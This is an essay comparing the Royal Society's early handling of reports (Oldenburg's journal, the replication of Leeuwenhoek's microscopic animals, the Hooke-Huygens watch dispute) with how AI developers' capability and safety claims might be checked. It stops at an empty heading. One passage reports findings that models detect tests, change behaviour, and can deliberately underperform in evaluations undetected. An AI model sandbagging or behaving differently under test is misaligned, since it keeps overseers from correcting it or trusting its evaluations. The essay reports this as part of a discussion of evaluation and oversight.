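# The Royal Society's Editing of Scientific Reports as a Precedent for Checking AI Developers' Claims

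## What the Royal Society did and what AI developers claim

The Royal Society of London is a scientific society that has met since 1660. From 1665 its secretaries, and later its committees, collected reports of observations and experiments from scattered correspondents, sometimes had other people check them, and published them. AI companies now publish reports on what their models can do and how safe they are, but outside readers have few ways to check them. The Society's practice is a possible precedent for a body that would check these reports. How useful it is depends on what the Society did in particular cases, which differs from its reputation.

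### The Society, its secretary and its journal

The Royal Society grew out of informal gatherings of intellectuals in London and Oxford. According to its published history, the first meeting was on 28 November 1660, after a lecture by the astronomer Christopher Wren at Gresham College in London. The members, or Fellows, were lawyers, merchants, physicians, aristocrats and landowners who shared an interest in natural philosophy, the older name for science. They met weekly, watched and discussed experiments, and gathered news by letter. By 1662 they had appointed a secretary, Henry Oldenburg, to manage the letters, and a curator of experiments, Robert Hooke, to oversee the experiments.

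In March 1665 Oldenburg started a periodical, the *Philosophical Transactions*, and filled much of it with extracts from his correspondence. The historian Aileen Fyfe, in *Behind the scenes of Philosophical Transactions*, describes the journal's early tie to the Society as informal. The Society took over the journal's management only in 1752, when a Committee of Papers began to vote on what to print. Under its rules, the Society took no responsibility for the truth of the contents. The Society dates the use of referees, specialists who read a paper and advise whether to publish it, from 1832.

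The Society's motto, *Nullius in verba*, dates from its charter of 1662, and the Society interprets it as "take nobody's word for it". For most of its journal's first two centuries, however, the Society did not test everything that appeared there.

### What AI developers publish

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. When they release a model, they usually publish evaluation scores, which are the model's results on sets of test questions or tasks. Some scores appear in the announcement to customers. More detail appears in a system card, a document that describes the company's tests of the model's abilities, dangers and safeguards. System cards can change after release. OpenAI (2026) amended the card for its GPT-6 Astra model on 22 September 2026, nineteen days after the launch, to note that it had updated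 some of the tests, and amended it again a week later to cover a new product.

A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic issued its first in February 2026 under its own safety policy and expected to publish another every three to six months. It said that its system cards analyse only some aspects of risk, chiefly capabilities with both beneficial and dangerous uses, and that the new reports would go further. The August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the report considers three routes to catastrophe: misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend), the automation of research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons.

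These documents contain two kinds of claim. A capability claim is a statement that a model can or cannot do a given thing. For instance, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and devise ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A safety claim is a statement that a model's risks are low enough or its safeguards good enough. In its August report, for example, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

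OpenAI's claim about Astra and a claim that a risk is low need different evidence. A few well-documented break-ins would provide most of the evidence needed to establish what OpenAI said about Astra. No comparable demonstration could establish that a risk is low, because that claim also covers situations nobody has tried, and because "low enough" depends on a judgement about how much risk people should accept. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish descriptive claims (the model gets a certain score on a test) from normative ones (the model is safe enough) in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They class a claim as normative when its authors use it to argue for releasing a model, to place the model above or below a danger threshold, or to call its safeguards adequate.

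Under that rule, the same finding can be a capability claim or a safety claim, depending on how the developer uses it. "The model could not help a novice make a pathogen" is a capability claim. If a developer offers it as a reason for release, it becomes a safety claim, and the developer has to show that the testers tried hard enough and that the novices in the test resembled real ones.

### Why outsiders cannot easily check

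The first obstacle is that developers keep much of the necessary material private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each sufficient disclosure. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The 2024 average was 58, but the two averages are not directly comparable because 55 of the indicators were new in 2025 and only nine carried over unchanged. The index measures only disclosure, so a company could score well and still be wrong about its model.

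Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts others would need to rerun them. Four companies published risk evaluations when they released their models, and only IBM's were reproducible. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test material, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memory. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than risks because good capability results help sell a model, while published risk results could expose a company to lawsuits.

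Even a long public report leaves gaps. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail to show whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They add that many of the missing details are legitimately confidential, so demanding that companies publish more would not solve the problem by itself. Anthropic's August report contains an example involving the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on traffic through the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. An outsider testing the public product would have had little chance of discovering this, because the public did not use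 those platforms.

Competition makes developers' claims harder to check. OpenAI called its model the best for software engineering to date in its launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*. One of the customers it quoted in support cited results from the customer's own internal coding tests. Rival developers have the skill to examine such a claim, but they have a stake in the result, and OpenAI has good reason not to show them how it built the model. Wan and colleagues think companies may see their investment in computing power as a competitive advantage and deliberately not disclose it.

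Publishing some results would also help attackers, who could use a full account of how a model broke into a protected system as instructions. Anthropic therefore redacted parts of its April 2026 risk report on a model called Mythos Preview. It said it removed text because it would increase the risk of misuse, or because it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify doing so. Only the first reason protects the public. Anthropic gave the full text to an internal team and promised it to some external reviewers. It also promised to ask both groups whether the redactions were appropriate. Everyone else has to trust that each redaction was made for one of these two reasons. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had separate sections on redactions and external review.

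Danger limits testing as well as publishing. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (renamed in February 2025, after the paper was written), explains that directly exploring a model's capacity to cause large-scale harm would itself be dangerous. Evaluators may use safer stand-in tasks instead, but they then have to show that success at those tasks is evidence about the dangerous capability.

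The last difficulty, which the early Society did not face, is that AI models may behave differently when they are tested. Hooke's instruments could fail in front of the Fellows, but not because the Fellows were present. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as saying that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. Its findings on evasion came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors, so they are stronger evidence of what the model can do than of what it does unprompted. Testers can also underestimate a model that hides nothing, because users may later get more out of it with better prompts, extra training or added software. The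 AI Security Institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the ceiling of a model's abilities.

For reasons like these, the institute offered its tests as independent verification of what companies say, and judged the science too young for anyone to certify a system as safe. Outside testing has grown since then. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. Huo also reports that doubts persist about the science and the evaluators' independence.

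### The six tasks of a neutral editor

A neutral editor, as the term applies here, is a body with no stake in the result that receives claims, has them checked, and decides what to circulate and in what words. "Checking" is too loose a word for what such a body does. The work divides into six tasks:

- *Registration* is recording who claimed what and when, without judging whether it is true. Fyfe notes that the Society treated the date on which it received a paper as the key date for priority, meaning the credit for being first. For an AI developer, registration could be as simple as depositing a dated copy of each system card, so that later amendments leave the original intact.
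- *Witnessing* is having named people see a result and attest to it. An engineer who watches a model exploit a flaw on the developer's own computers is a witness. The engineer can confirm that it happened, and may have no idea how often it fails.
- *Replication* is someone other than the claimant producing the result again. For most AI claims this requires access to the model as well as to the prompts and code.
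- *Selection* is choosing which of the submitted claims to pass on. The Society's minute books suggest, on Fyfe's reading, that perhaps a quarter of the papers submitted in the 1780s went unpublished.
- *Endorsement* is a body stating in its own name that a claim is true. Certifying a model as safe would be endorsement of the most demanding sort.
- *Circulation or withholding* is deciding who may read a claim, and in what form. In 1782 the Society's president, Joseph Banks, was reading a manuscript from Vienna in which Jan Ingen-Housz had mixed good experiments with abuse of the chemist Joseph Priestley. Banks planned to cut the abuse and read the experiments to the Society, and the surviving manuscript has whole pages crossed out.

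A body can perform some of these tasks without the others. Registration needs a clerk and a reliable calendar, while endorsement needs expertise and risks the body's reputation. An editor can select a paper for print without endorsing it, and a result that honest people witnessed can still fail to replicate. Some of the tasks also conflict. If an editor withholds the method behind a dangerous finding, fewer people can replicate it, and readers have to rely more on the editor's word.

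The Society's authors competed for credit, and sometimes for money, but the frontier developers reporting to a modern editor would be commercial rivals whose sales depend on what the editor circulates. They also control access to the models the editor would need to examine, and some of their most important findings are unsafe to publish. Which of the six tasks could a neutral editor carry out under those conditions, and which would require access or powers that the Society never had?

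## Henry Oldenburg's letters and journal, 1665–1677

Henry Oldenburg did most of the selecting and circulating for the first twelve years of the *Philosophical Transactions*. Born in Bremen, he had tutored the sons of English noblemen and served as an envoy to Oliver Cromwell before he became the Society's secretary. He wrote in six languages, and the poet John Milton thought his English the best he had heard from a foreigner, according to the University of St Andrews' *History of Phil Trans*. The Society paid him nothing in the early years, so he tried to earn part of his living by selling news.

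In August 1664 Oldenburg asked the chemist Robert Boyle, who employed him as a translator and literary agent, to suggest subscribers for a handwritten newsletter at eight to ten pounds a year. Nothing came of it. Moxham (2016) recounts in *Authors, Editors and Newsmongers* that Oldenburg then found more than 300 buyers for a printed journal at ten or eleven shillings a year. Moxham considers the early *Transactions* closer to a newsletter than to a learned journal. Its readers paid to learn what other people were working on, including unfinished experiments and some hearsay.

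### From letter to printed report

Many reports began with a request from Oldenburg. In March 1664, a year before the journal existed, he wrote to Richard Norwood in Bermuda and John Winthrop in Connecticut, asking them to observe a coming conjunction, the apparent meeting of two bodies in the sky, and send the Society their results. Gotti (2014), in *Scientific Interaction Within Henry Oldenburg's Letter Network*, quotes these letters and others that are more insistent, including one in which Oldenburg promises never to stop urging the philosopher Spinoza to publish. Oldenburg later put requests in the journal too, such as a list of questions for travellers to Surat and other parts of the East Indies. He claimed at least 50 correspondents. The naturalist Martin Lister remembered more than 70, and recalled Oldenburg saying that he always had pen, ink and paper ready to reply when he read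 a letter.

Oldenburg usually translated letters that arrived in foreign languages. He often read all or part of a letter aloud at the Society's weekly meeting, where the Fellows discussed it and sometimes added experiments of their own. The Society could then enter the report in its handwritten register.

The next step was to take extracts. Gotti notes that writers commonly put personal news at the beginning or end of a letter and the science in the middle, which made it easy to leave the private parts out of a copy. Oldenburg did much more than remove private news. He cut letters from three English correspondents down to the details he wanted, and set one man's account of two birth defects beside a report of two more from Paris. He made a short item on magnetism by combining a French astronomer's question, remarks from two English gentlemen and suggestions for experiments that nobody had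 yet performed.

Finally, Oldenburg needed a bookseller and a licence to print, which the Society's Council could grant under its charter. In mid-1665 the print run was 1,000 copies, priced at a shilling each. He took 50 for his correspondents. An issue broke even at about 300 sales.

Edmund King's paper on the behaviour of ants went through nearly all of these stages. King read it to the Society in September 1666, the Society entered it in the register, and Oldenburg printed it about six months later in King's own words. Oldenburg also printed many items that had been neither read at a meeting nor entered in the register. Moxham compared the journal with the Society's minutes and found no mention there of 62 of the 118 articles from 1665 and 1666, or of 29 of the 44 from 1675. Fellows' diaries mention some reports that the minutes omit, so the number the Society never heard may be somewhat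 lower. Even so, readers could not assume that the Society had heard or approved a report because it was in print. Oldenburg also had a commercial reason to look beyond the meetings for material, since the Fellows were his most obvious customers and had little reason to buy a digest of their own meetings.

### Why people wrote to him

Oldenburg could offer his correspondents credit for their work. Isaac Newton was still little known in 1672, when the journal printed his first papers on light and colours. Gotti quotes the historian Marie Boas Hall's judgement that Newton would never have published them without Oldenburg, who encouraged him with praise and with news of how others had received his work.

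He also gave his correspondents news in return for theirs. When the astronomer Johannes Hevelius wrote from Danzig about his observations, Oldenburg replied with news of telescope-making in Rome and of a lens-polishing method that a Fellow of the Society was developing. He told Lister that he "made one Letter answer another". He could use one correspondent's report in his replies to several others, so he had more to offer each of them as more people wrote to him.

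The third attraction was a dated record, but this did not satisfy everyone. In 1669 Oldenburg printed Christopher Wren's laws of motion without mentioning that the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens had independently sent in very similar ones. Huygens complained, and Oldenburg answered that nobody could suspect either man of plagiarism because the Society's register contained Huygens's contribution. That settled priority for anyone who could consult the register, but it was a manuscript book in London, and Huygens evidently wanted the rest of Europe to know as well. He published his account in the *Journal des Sçavans*, a Parisian periodical that had started two months before Oldenburg's, and Oldenburg reprinted it.

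Correspondents also had to accept that others would copy their letters. Oldenburg sometimes asked permission to print a letter, but more often he treated the sending of it as consent. In 1665 the French astronomer Adrien Auzout printed one of Oldenburg's own letters. When Oldenburg objected, Auzout replied that he saw little difference between printing scientific letters and lending them to learned men who could copy them out. Oldenburg's first issue included two pieces he had translated from the *Journal des Sçavans* without naming it as their source. He presented one, an obituary of the mathematician Pierre de Fermat, as though it had reached him in a letter.

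On matters of delay and discretion he mostly followed his own sense of what people would tolerate. Historians have found only three clear cases in his lifetime in which the Society gave orders about a particular paper:

- In the spring of 1665, when England was at war with the Dutch, the president held back an account of trials of a double-hulled ship until the king had learned the results.
- In 1672 the Society delayed Hooke's criticism of Newton's paper on colours, because so quick a refutation might look disrespectful.
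- In 1677 the Council ordered Oldenburg to print a paper by the Duke of Norfolk, whose family had housed the Society after the Great Fire.

None of these orders depended on whether a claim was true. Oldenburg's discretion did not satisfy everyone, and Hooke came to believe that Oldenburg was giving away secrets.

### The risks of a network in wartime

England fought the Dutch from 1665 to 1667 and again from 1672 to 1674, so Oldenburg's letters often crossed hostile borders. The Society's charter gave it the right to correspond with foreigners on scientific subjects "without any molestation", but in practice Oldenburg also needed Sir Joseph Williamson, a Fellow who kept the government's State Paper Office, to get his foreign mail through in wartime. Correspondents abroad addressed their letters to "Monsieur Grubendol", an anagram of Oldenburg. According to the University of St Andrews history,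 Oldenburg searched the letters for political news and passed it to Williamson. This arrangement kept the network open but compromised his neutrality.

In June 1667 Dutch ships raided the English fleet in the River Medway, and the authorities locked Oldenburg in the Tower of London, despite the charter and his official contacts, because they suspected that his foreign correspondence was political. The Royal Society catalogue dates his imprisonment from 20 June to 26 August. The diarist Samuel Pepys attributed it to remarks in a letter to Paris. John Evelyn, another Fellow, needed an order from the Secretary of State to visit him. In his diary for 8 August, Evelyn wrote that he was confident Oldenburg would "prove an innocent person".

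While Oldenburg was in the Tower, someone else published an issue of the journal that appeared to accept a French claim to the first human blood transfusion. He disowned the issue after his release. Articles from abroad fell from 51% of the total in 1665 and 1666 to 32% in 1667, and Moxham thinks the imprisonment may explain the drop. By 17 September 1667 Oldenburg was back at work, writing to Boyle to ask if he could print Boyle's experiments on heat and flame. *Henry Oldenburg's Fear of the Post*, in Shells and Pebbles, argues that he held his network of correspondents together more through his languages, manners and friendships than through his office, and that none of his successors as secretary built one as extensive.

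### Whether Oldenburg invented peer review

Scientists often credit Oldenburg with inventing peer review, in which specialists judge research before a journal publishes it. For example, Bower, Beeman and Cornelis (2018), in *Advancing computational studies of the nervous system*, write that he intended his journal from the outset to provide "certification", which they equate with peer review. Moxham and Fyfe (2017), in *The Royal Society and the Prehistory of Peer Review, 1665-1965*, think this belief is wrong. They connect it with an influential 1971 article by the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton, which discussed the early Society and then skipped to the twentieth century. People who credit Oldenburg cite letters he wrote to Boyle in 1664, but those letters predate the journal and concern the Society's role and its manuscript records.

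On 1 March 1665 the Council ordered that it would license the journal after "some of the members" had reviewed it. This order seems to support the popular story, since monthly review by Fellows would have given the journal something like a review board, but the evidence suggests that they did not review it every month. Moxham points out that the Council's minutes always record the licensing of a book but omit many of Oldenburg's 136 issues. Works often received a licence on the word of whoever was presiding, apparently without debate. When plague stopped the Society from meeting in 1665, the University of Oxford licensed three issues instead. Licensing was part of state censorship, and its official purpose was to keep sedition and heresy out of print.

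Apart from the three Oxford issues, the Society licensed the journal from 1665 to 1708, along with about fifty books. Moxham and Fyfe found one recorded refusal of any work, and no clear case in which the Council turned down an item meant for the journal. The single refusal would not by itself show that scrutiny was light, since authors might have quietly withdrawn or corrected weak work, but there is also no sign of regular scrutiny. Oldenburg had to search for material to print rather than choose among submissions. He set out no clear standard for what he would print, and only occasionally referred to anyone's judgement but his own. The journal was his private venture, and in 1666 he told readers that it was "a meer mistake" to think the Society published it.

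Oldenburg had ways of warning readers about a doubtful claim. When Christoph Sand wrote from Hamburg with a new account of how pearls form, Oldenburg considered it "destitute of proof", asked Sand what grounds he had, and printed Sand's reply. In 1674 the Fellows felt that an astronomer named Wasmuth had promised more than he could deliver. Oldenburg printed Wasmuth's letter anyway, but added that he hoped Wasmuth would not fall short of his "very large promises".

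Oldenburg also printed objections. In 1665 Auzout criticised Hooke for proposing a lens-grinding machine that he had not tried out. Oldenburg sent Hooke the criticism with his own notes, apparently to provoke a forceful answer, and printed the criticism and Hooke's reply together. Hooke wrote that he wished Auzout had corrected him by experiment instead of speculation, while Auzout said he would go on doubting the machine until Hooke made it work. Readers could see what evidence was missing. But Moxham observes that Oldenburg had no procedure for deciding between rival claims and denied having any authority to do so.

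Two episodes count in favour of an early origin for peer review. One concerns *Micrographia*, Hooke's illustrated book of microscope observations, which the Council approved in November 1664 according to the Edward Worth Library. The Council tried to persuade Hooke to cut some of the more speculative passages. When that failed, it insisted that he include a disclaimer absolving the Society of responsibility for them. Somebody had clearly read the book for its science and not only for sedition. Yet the Council let the speculative passages appear. Moxham and Fyfe conclude that a licence reflected the Council's view of whether a book would bring the Society credit, more than any endorsement of the book's claims.

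The other episode is closer to modern refereeing. In 1669 George Sinclair, a Scottish natural philosopher who had lost his post at Glasgow University, complained in print that the Society had failed to register his work. Oldenburg replied in the *Transactions* that Sinclair's papers had gone to Sir Robert Moray, a senior Fellow. Moray had found "nothing new or extraordinary" in them and reported that Boyle had already published most of the contents. In a page on early peer review for the Royal Society's website, Moxham calls this the first confirmed rejection of a scientific piece based on a referee's report.

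The dates complicate that description. In a letter from Glasgow of 29 December 1662, more than two years before the journal began, Sinclair was already discussing with Moray whether to publish his papers. If these were the papers in dispute, Moray was probably deciding whether to show them to the Society's meeting, since the journal did not yet exist. His verdict also favoured Boyle, Oldenburg's patron, and Oldenburg later accused Sinclair of plagiarising from Boyle. Moxham notes that Oldenburg avoided criticising the work he reported, except when it came from people who challenged Boyle. So a knowledgeable reader did judge a paper's originality and keep it out of the record, which is part of what a referee does. But the Society did not routinely ask for such opinions until the 1830s, and in this case neither the reader nor the editor was clearly independent.

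### Leeuwenhoek's little animals

The Society did its most demanding checks at its meetings, sometimes only after Oldenburg had printed the claim. The best-documented example began on 9 October 1676, when Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft who made his own microscopes, wrote to Oldenburg that he had discovered living creatures in rainwater, well water, sea water, melted snow and water in which he had soaked pepper. He said they were vast in number and far too small to see with the naked eye.

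Leeuwenhoek wrote in Dutch, and the Society did not hear the first part of the letter until 1 February 1677 because nobody had translated it sooner. (London dates follow the English calendar, then ten days behind the Dutch one.) It heard the rest at two more meetings that month. Oldenburg translated the letter himself, and according to Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *The Royal Society published part of Leeuwenhoek's Letter L-040 of 9 October*, he printed less than half of the original. The extract still filled eleven pages, while most articles in that volume filled two to five. If the issue's date of March 1677 is right, readers had the claim about eight months before anyone in London managed to see the animals.

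Oldenburg made smaller cuts to the letters that followed. Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *1677*, a page on a website about Leeuwenhoek's life and work, identifies two of them. From a letter of 23 March, Oldenburg removed a postscript complaining that he could not find time to translate Leeuwenhoek's letters. From one of 14 May, he removed a closing question about how Leeuwenhoek's observations compared with other people's. An editor had ordinary reasons to drop such remarks, but the second cut hid from readers the useful fact that Leeuwenhoek was still waiting to hear whether anyone agreed with him.

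The Fellows wanted to see the animals for themselves. At the first reading in February they asked Leeuwenhoek for his method, and two weeks later they asked again, so that the Society "might be enabled to confirm his observations". In March he sent an account of how he examined water, but he kept his best methods secret. Hooke still remarked on this secrecy in a 1678 book, excerpted in Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Lectures and collections*. On 29 March the Society asked Nehemiah Grew, a physician skilled with the microscope, to look for the animals using an extract from the letters as a guide, but he could not find them.

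Leeuwenhoek offered the testimony of eight people in the Netherlands, who signed five statements between May and August 1677 that they had seen the creatures. They included three clergymen, a notary, a lawyer, a doctor and a medical student. The student, Robert Gordon, reported as many as 20,000 animals in a quantity of pepper water no larger than a grain of millet. Aldert Hodenpijl reported more than 30,000. Two Lutheran pastors reported at least 200 in one-fiftieth of their sample, while the notary, the lawyer and the doctor reported more than 500 in each of 90 parts. If those samples were about the same size as Gordon's, the comparable totals are roughly 10,000 and 45,000.

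These statements made it very unlikely that Leeuwenhoek had invented the animals, since eight respectable people would have had to lie for him. They were much weaker evidence that his microscopes were reliable, because the witnesses saw what he showed them, presumably through his lenses. He had also chosen the witnesses. Their counts varied so widely that they are better read as evidence that the animals were very numerous than as measurements. The customers an AI developer quotes when it launches a model are in much the same position, since the developer chose them too.

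Oldenburg died in September 1677, before the statements reached London. On 15 October the Society learned that they had arrived and asked Hooke to build a microscope that might match Leeuwenhoek's. The Fellows heard the statements read on 1 November. At the same meeting, as described in Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Robert Hooke failed to demonstrate "minute animals" in pump water*, Hooke examined ordinary pump water in very thin glass tubes and found nothing. The Fellows told him to try again with pepper water, thinner tubes and a better microscope. Lens on Leeuwenhoek dismisses the Delft statements as irrelevant, or at least redundant, because Hooke was about to succeed. But the Fellows did not know that he would, and after Grew's failure and Hooke's, the testimony of eight witnesses was probably one of their better reasons to persist.

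Hooke failed again on 8 November. He had improved the microscope and its lighting, and he used water in which whole peppercorns had soaked for two or three days, according to Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Robert Hooke again failed, using an improved microscope*. The members speculated about what had gone wrong. Neither failure was strong evidence against Leeuwenhoek, because the first attempt used pump water instead of the pepper water he had described, and the peppercorns in the second turned out to need more time. When an investigator has only part of the method, a failed attempt may mean the claim is false or he has missed a step. An outside tester who cannot get an AI model to do what its developer reports faces the same problem.

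A week later Hooke brought water in which the pepper had soaked for nine or ten days, and it contained the animals, which he had been watching all week. The minutes, transcribed in Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Robert Hooke finally succeeded in replicating Leeuwenhoek's observations of little animals*, describe them as tiny clear bubbles, shaped like eggs, that swam with the larger end in front. The minutes name nine people who saw them, including Wren and Grew, mention "divers others", and conclude that there was "no longer any doubt" of the discovery. Hooke took the minutes himself, so he recorded the verdict on his own experiment, but he did so on behalf of a roomful of people who had looked through the microscope and could have objected.

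The Delft witnesses could not rule out a flaw in Leeuwenhoek's lenses or a peculiarity of the local water, but Hooke could, because he had used his own microscope and prepared his own water. The people who watched his demonstration gave the Society better grounds to believe him than his word alone. This confirmation came more than thirteen months after Leeuwenhoek's letter and covered only part of it. The Fellows agreed that the animals existed in great numbers, but they did not verify Leeuwenhoek's counts.

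They also disagreed about where the animals came from. Wren and two others thought the animals arose directly from the pepper or the water, without parents of their own kind. Hooke and his supporters thought they hatched from eggs, which might have floated in the air and come down with the rain, or stuck to the pepper before it went into the water. The Society ordered further trials with plain rainwater and with rainwater in which wheat, barley and other seeds had soaked. Wren suggested baking the pepper first, since heat would probably kill any eggs.

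## Disputes in which the editor had a stake, 1675 and 1712

When two people claimed the same discovery, Oldenburg usually printed both accounts and left readers to decide. This was harder to do fairly when he stood to gain from one of the claims. In 1675 Robert Hooke accused him of helping a foreign rival profit from Hooke's invention, and the Society's Council cleared him. In 1712 a committee of the Society judged a dispute to which its president, Isaac Newton, was a party.

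### The spring-regulated watch

The speed of a seventeenth-century watch depended on a small wheel, the balance, that swung back and forth. The swings were uneven, so the watch kept poor time. A spiral spring fixed to the wheel's axis makes the swings nearly equal by pulling the wheel back after each one. Inventors hoped that a watch with such a spring would keep time at sea, where a navigator could work out his longitude by comparing local time with the time at home. In February 1675 a member of the Council promised to get Hooke £1,000, or £150 a year, for a method of finding longitude.

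Christiaan Huygens designed his version in Paris. In letters printed in his *Oeuvres complètes. Tome VII. Correspondance 1670-1675*, he described staying in a clockmaker's shop on 22 January 1675 until the first model was finished, and telling three colleagues about it the next day. On 30 January he wrote to Oldenburg that he had a new kind of watch, and gave its principle as an anagram, which dated his claim without revealing the design. He explained the principle in a letter of 20 February. The Society's archive records that the letter was read on 18 February by the English calendar.

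Hooke told the same meeting that he had invented such a watch years before, that craftsmen had made some, and that the Society's records and several members could confirm it. The Society ordered that Huygens be thanked and told what had been done in London and why it had not succeeded. Oldenburg passed this on in March, but he did not mention Hooke when he printed Huygens's description in the *Transactions* that month. He had made a similar omission six years earlier, when he left Huygens out of the printed account of the laws of motion.

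In his letter of 20 February, Huygens also offered his right to seek an English patent on the watch to either the Society or Oldenburg, whichever could use it. According to *Huygens and the Royal Society* (1996), Huygens and a Scottish nobleman had quarrelled in the 1660s over a clock for use at sea, and Sir Robert Moray had persuaded them to patent it in the Society's name. This time, as Shapin recounts in *Rough Trade*, Oldenburg himself offered the watch to the king for a patent. Huygens later told the Society's president, Lord Brouncker, that Oldenburg deserved some profit from the inventions he took such care to publish, and probably needed it more than any of his other friends in England. Huygens's motive was generous, but his offer gave the editor of the *Transactions* a financial interest in an invention he was reporting.

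### What Hooke alleged and what the letters show

Hooke made his case in the autumn of 1675, in a postscript to a book on instruments for viewing the sun. His account, reprinted in Huygens's collected works, goes back to about 1660, when he negotiated with several "Persons of Honour" to sell his inventions for several thousand pounds. To convince them, he revealed that he used a spring on the balance. The deal failed over a clause that would have given the profits to anyone who improved on his principles. He wrote that he lectured at Gresham College in 1664 on more than twenty ways of applying springs to watches, to an audience that included strangers. He added that Oldenburg knew all this and that Huygens had probably heard of it.

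The first version of Hooke's book was harsher. In *H. Oldenburg à Christiaan Huygens*, a letter of 25 October 1675, Oldenburg complained that Hooke had called him Huygens's spy and accused him of cheating Hooke out of the profit. Brouncker had found out about the book by accident. Oldenburg wrote in November that Brouncker had made Hooke remove the worst passages before any copies were sold.

Hooke was right that he had worked on the idea first. Oldenburg conceded in print that Hooke had commissioned watches of this kind "some Years ago", but said none had succeeded. Worn & Wound's *The Greatest Horological Inventions of All Time* reports that an unfinished patent application, drawn up for Hooke between 1663 and 1665, was found in 1991.

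The evidence that Oldenburg betrayed Hooke is much thinner. Oldenburg wrote to Huygens about Hooke's pendulum clock in January 1666, and the Society's archive lists another of his letters to Huygens, from July 1669, as partly "concerning Hooke's pocket watch". The catalogue does not record whether Oldenburg described a spring. The 1669 letter does complicate Huygens's defence, because Huygens told Brouncker that he first heard of Hooke's claims in March 1675. He may have meant Hooke's claim to this particular design, but he had known for years that Hooke was working on a watch. aBlogtoWatch uses Hooke's notes of Society meetings to argue that Huygens could have received word of the invention, and perhaps even the original minutes, through Oldenburg's letters, but this shows only that Oldenburg had the opportunity to pass them on.

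Describing the watch to Huygens might not have broken any rule either. The Society's 1663 statutes barred Fellows from giving copies of its records to non-members, but Huygens had been a Fellow since that year. And Hooke could hardly call something secret if he had shown it to strangers at Gresham College.

Modern writers disagree about how to divide the credit. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry, *Pre-balance-spring era watch movement by Thomas Tompion c.1671*, treats the two inventions as independent. According to Worn & Wound, Hooke probably had the idea first and Huygens built the first working watch, while the watchmaker Rob Memel argues in *Who Invented the Balance Spring?* that Huygens's role was crucial. *Huygens and the Royal Society* attributes much of the quarrel to rival factions in the Society, and treats Hooke's attacks as aimed at Oldenburg as much as at Huygens.

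### How the Council cleared its secretary

Oldenburg replied to Hooke in the *Transactions* in November 1675. In the text reprinted in Huygens's collected works, he gave the dates of Huygens's letters and pointed out that Hooke had copied the drawing of the watch at a meeting, knew it was about to be printed, and had not asked to be mentioned. He also argued that able people often invent the same thing independently. He called this "the very Truth of the Matter", but left out the patent rights, the main reason a reader might have doubted him.

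Hooke attacked Oldenburg again the next year in a postscript to *Lampas*, a book about lamps. According to the Royal Society's *Minutes of meeting*, on 12 October 1676 the Council ordered the Society's printer, John Martyn, to announce that he had not seen the postscript before printing it and knew of no grounds for the accusations. If he refused, he would lose his post. The minutes for 2 November record that the Council asked two members, William Croone and Abraham Hill, to draft a statement "on behalf of Mr Oldenburgs integrity and faithfullness", so they knew what they were supposed to conclude before they started.

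The Council approved their draft on 20 November, and Oldenburg printed it as *A Declaration of the Council of the Royal Society*. It stated that he had "carried himself faithfully and honestly" in managing the Society's correspondence and had given Hooke no just cause for complaint, but it did not state who had invented the watch. The Society had endorsed Oldenburg himself, though it seldom endorsed the claims in its journal.

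Oldenburg attended all three of these meetings, as well as the one on 23 November at which the Council ordered the declaration printed. Hooke is not on any of the attendance lists, and the minutes do not mention anyone hearing his side. Brouncker, who presided, had a smaller interest. A year earlier he had ordered one of the new watches from Huygens. Oldenburg told Huygens that Brouncker preferred gold in the same letter in which he thanked Huygens for vouching for him to Brouncker. Brouncker seems to have been a paying customer, so the watch was hardly a bribe, but he was judging a complaint about a product he had chosen to buy.

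On 2 November the Council allowed Oldenburg to publish the passage about the patent, and he printed it directly after the declaration, 21 months after Huygens had made the offer. If he had printed it beside the description of the watch in March 1675, Hooke could still have claimed the invention, but he would have had much less reason to suspect a secret arrangement. Early disclosure would probably have calmed the dispute more than any of the other missing safeguards.

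Recusal, or having Oldenburg withdraw from the decision because of his interest in it, would have made less difference. Seven others would have remained on 20 November, led by a president who had already taken his side. A hearing for Hooke might have changed the wording. Hooke could have asked what Oldenburg had written to Huygens in 1669 about Hooke's pocket watch, and the Council would then have found it harder to say that Hooke had no just cause at all.

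In 1669 the Society sent Huygens a paper by John Collins on Huygens's mathematical quarrel with James Gregory. Collins was a Fellow who favoured Gregory, and Huygens protested that if the Society relied on the paper, it would be judging "after hearing only one side of the case".

Paris had outside judges, at least for patents. A priest named Jean de Hautefeuille opposed Huygens's French patent in 1675, and his written case went before a court. A London court might well have cleared Oldenburg too, since there was little evidence that he had betrayed anyone, but Hooke could not have dismissed its verdict as the work of Oldenburg's friends.

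### Newton's committee

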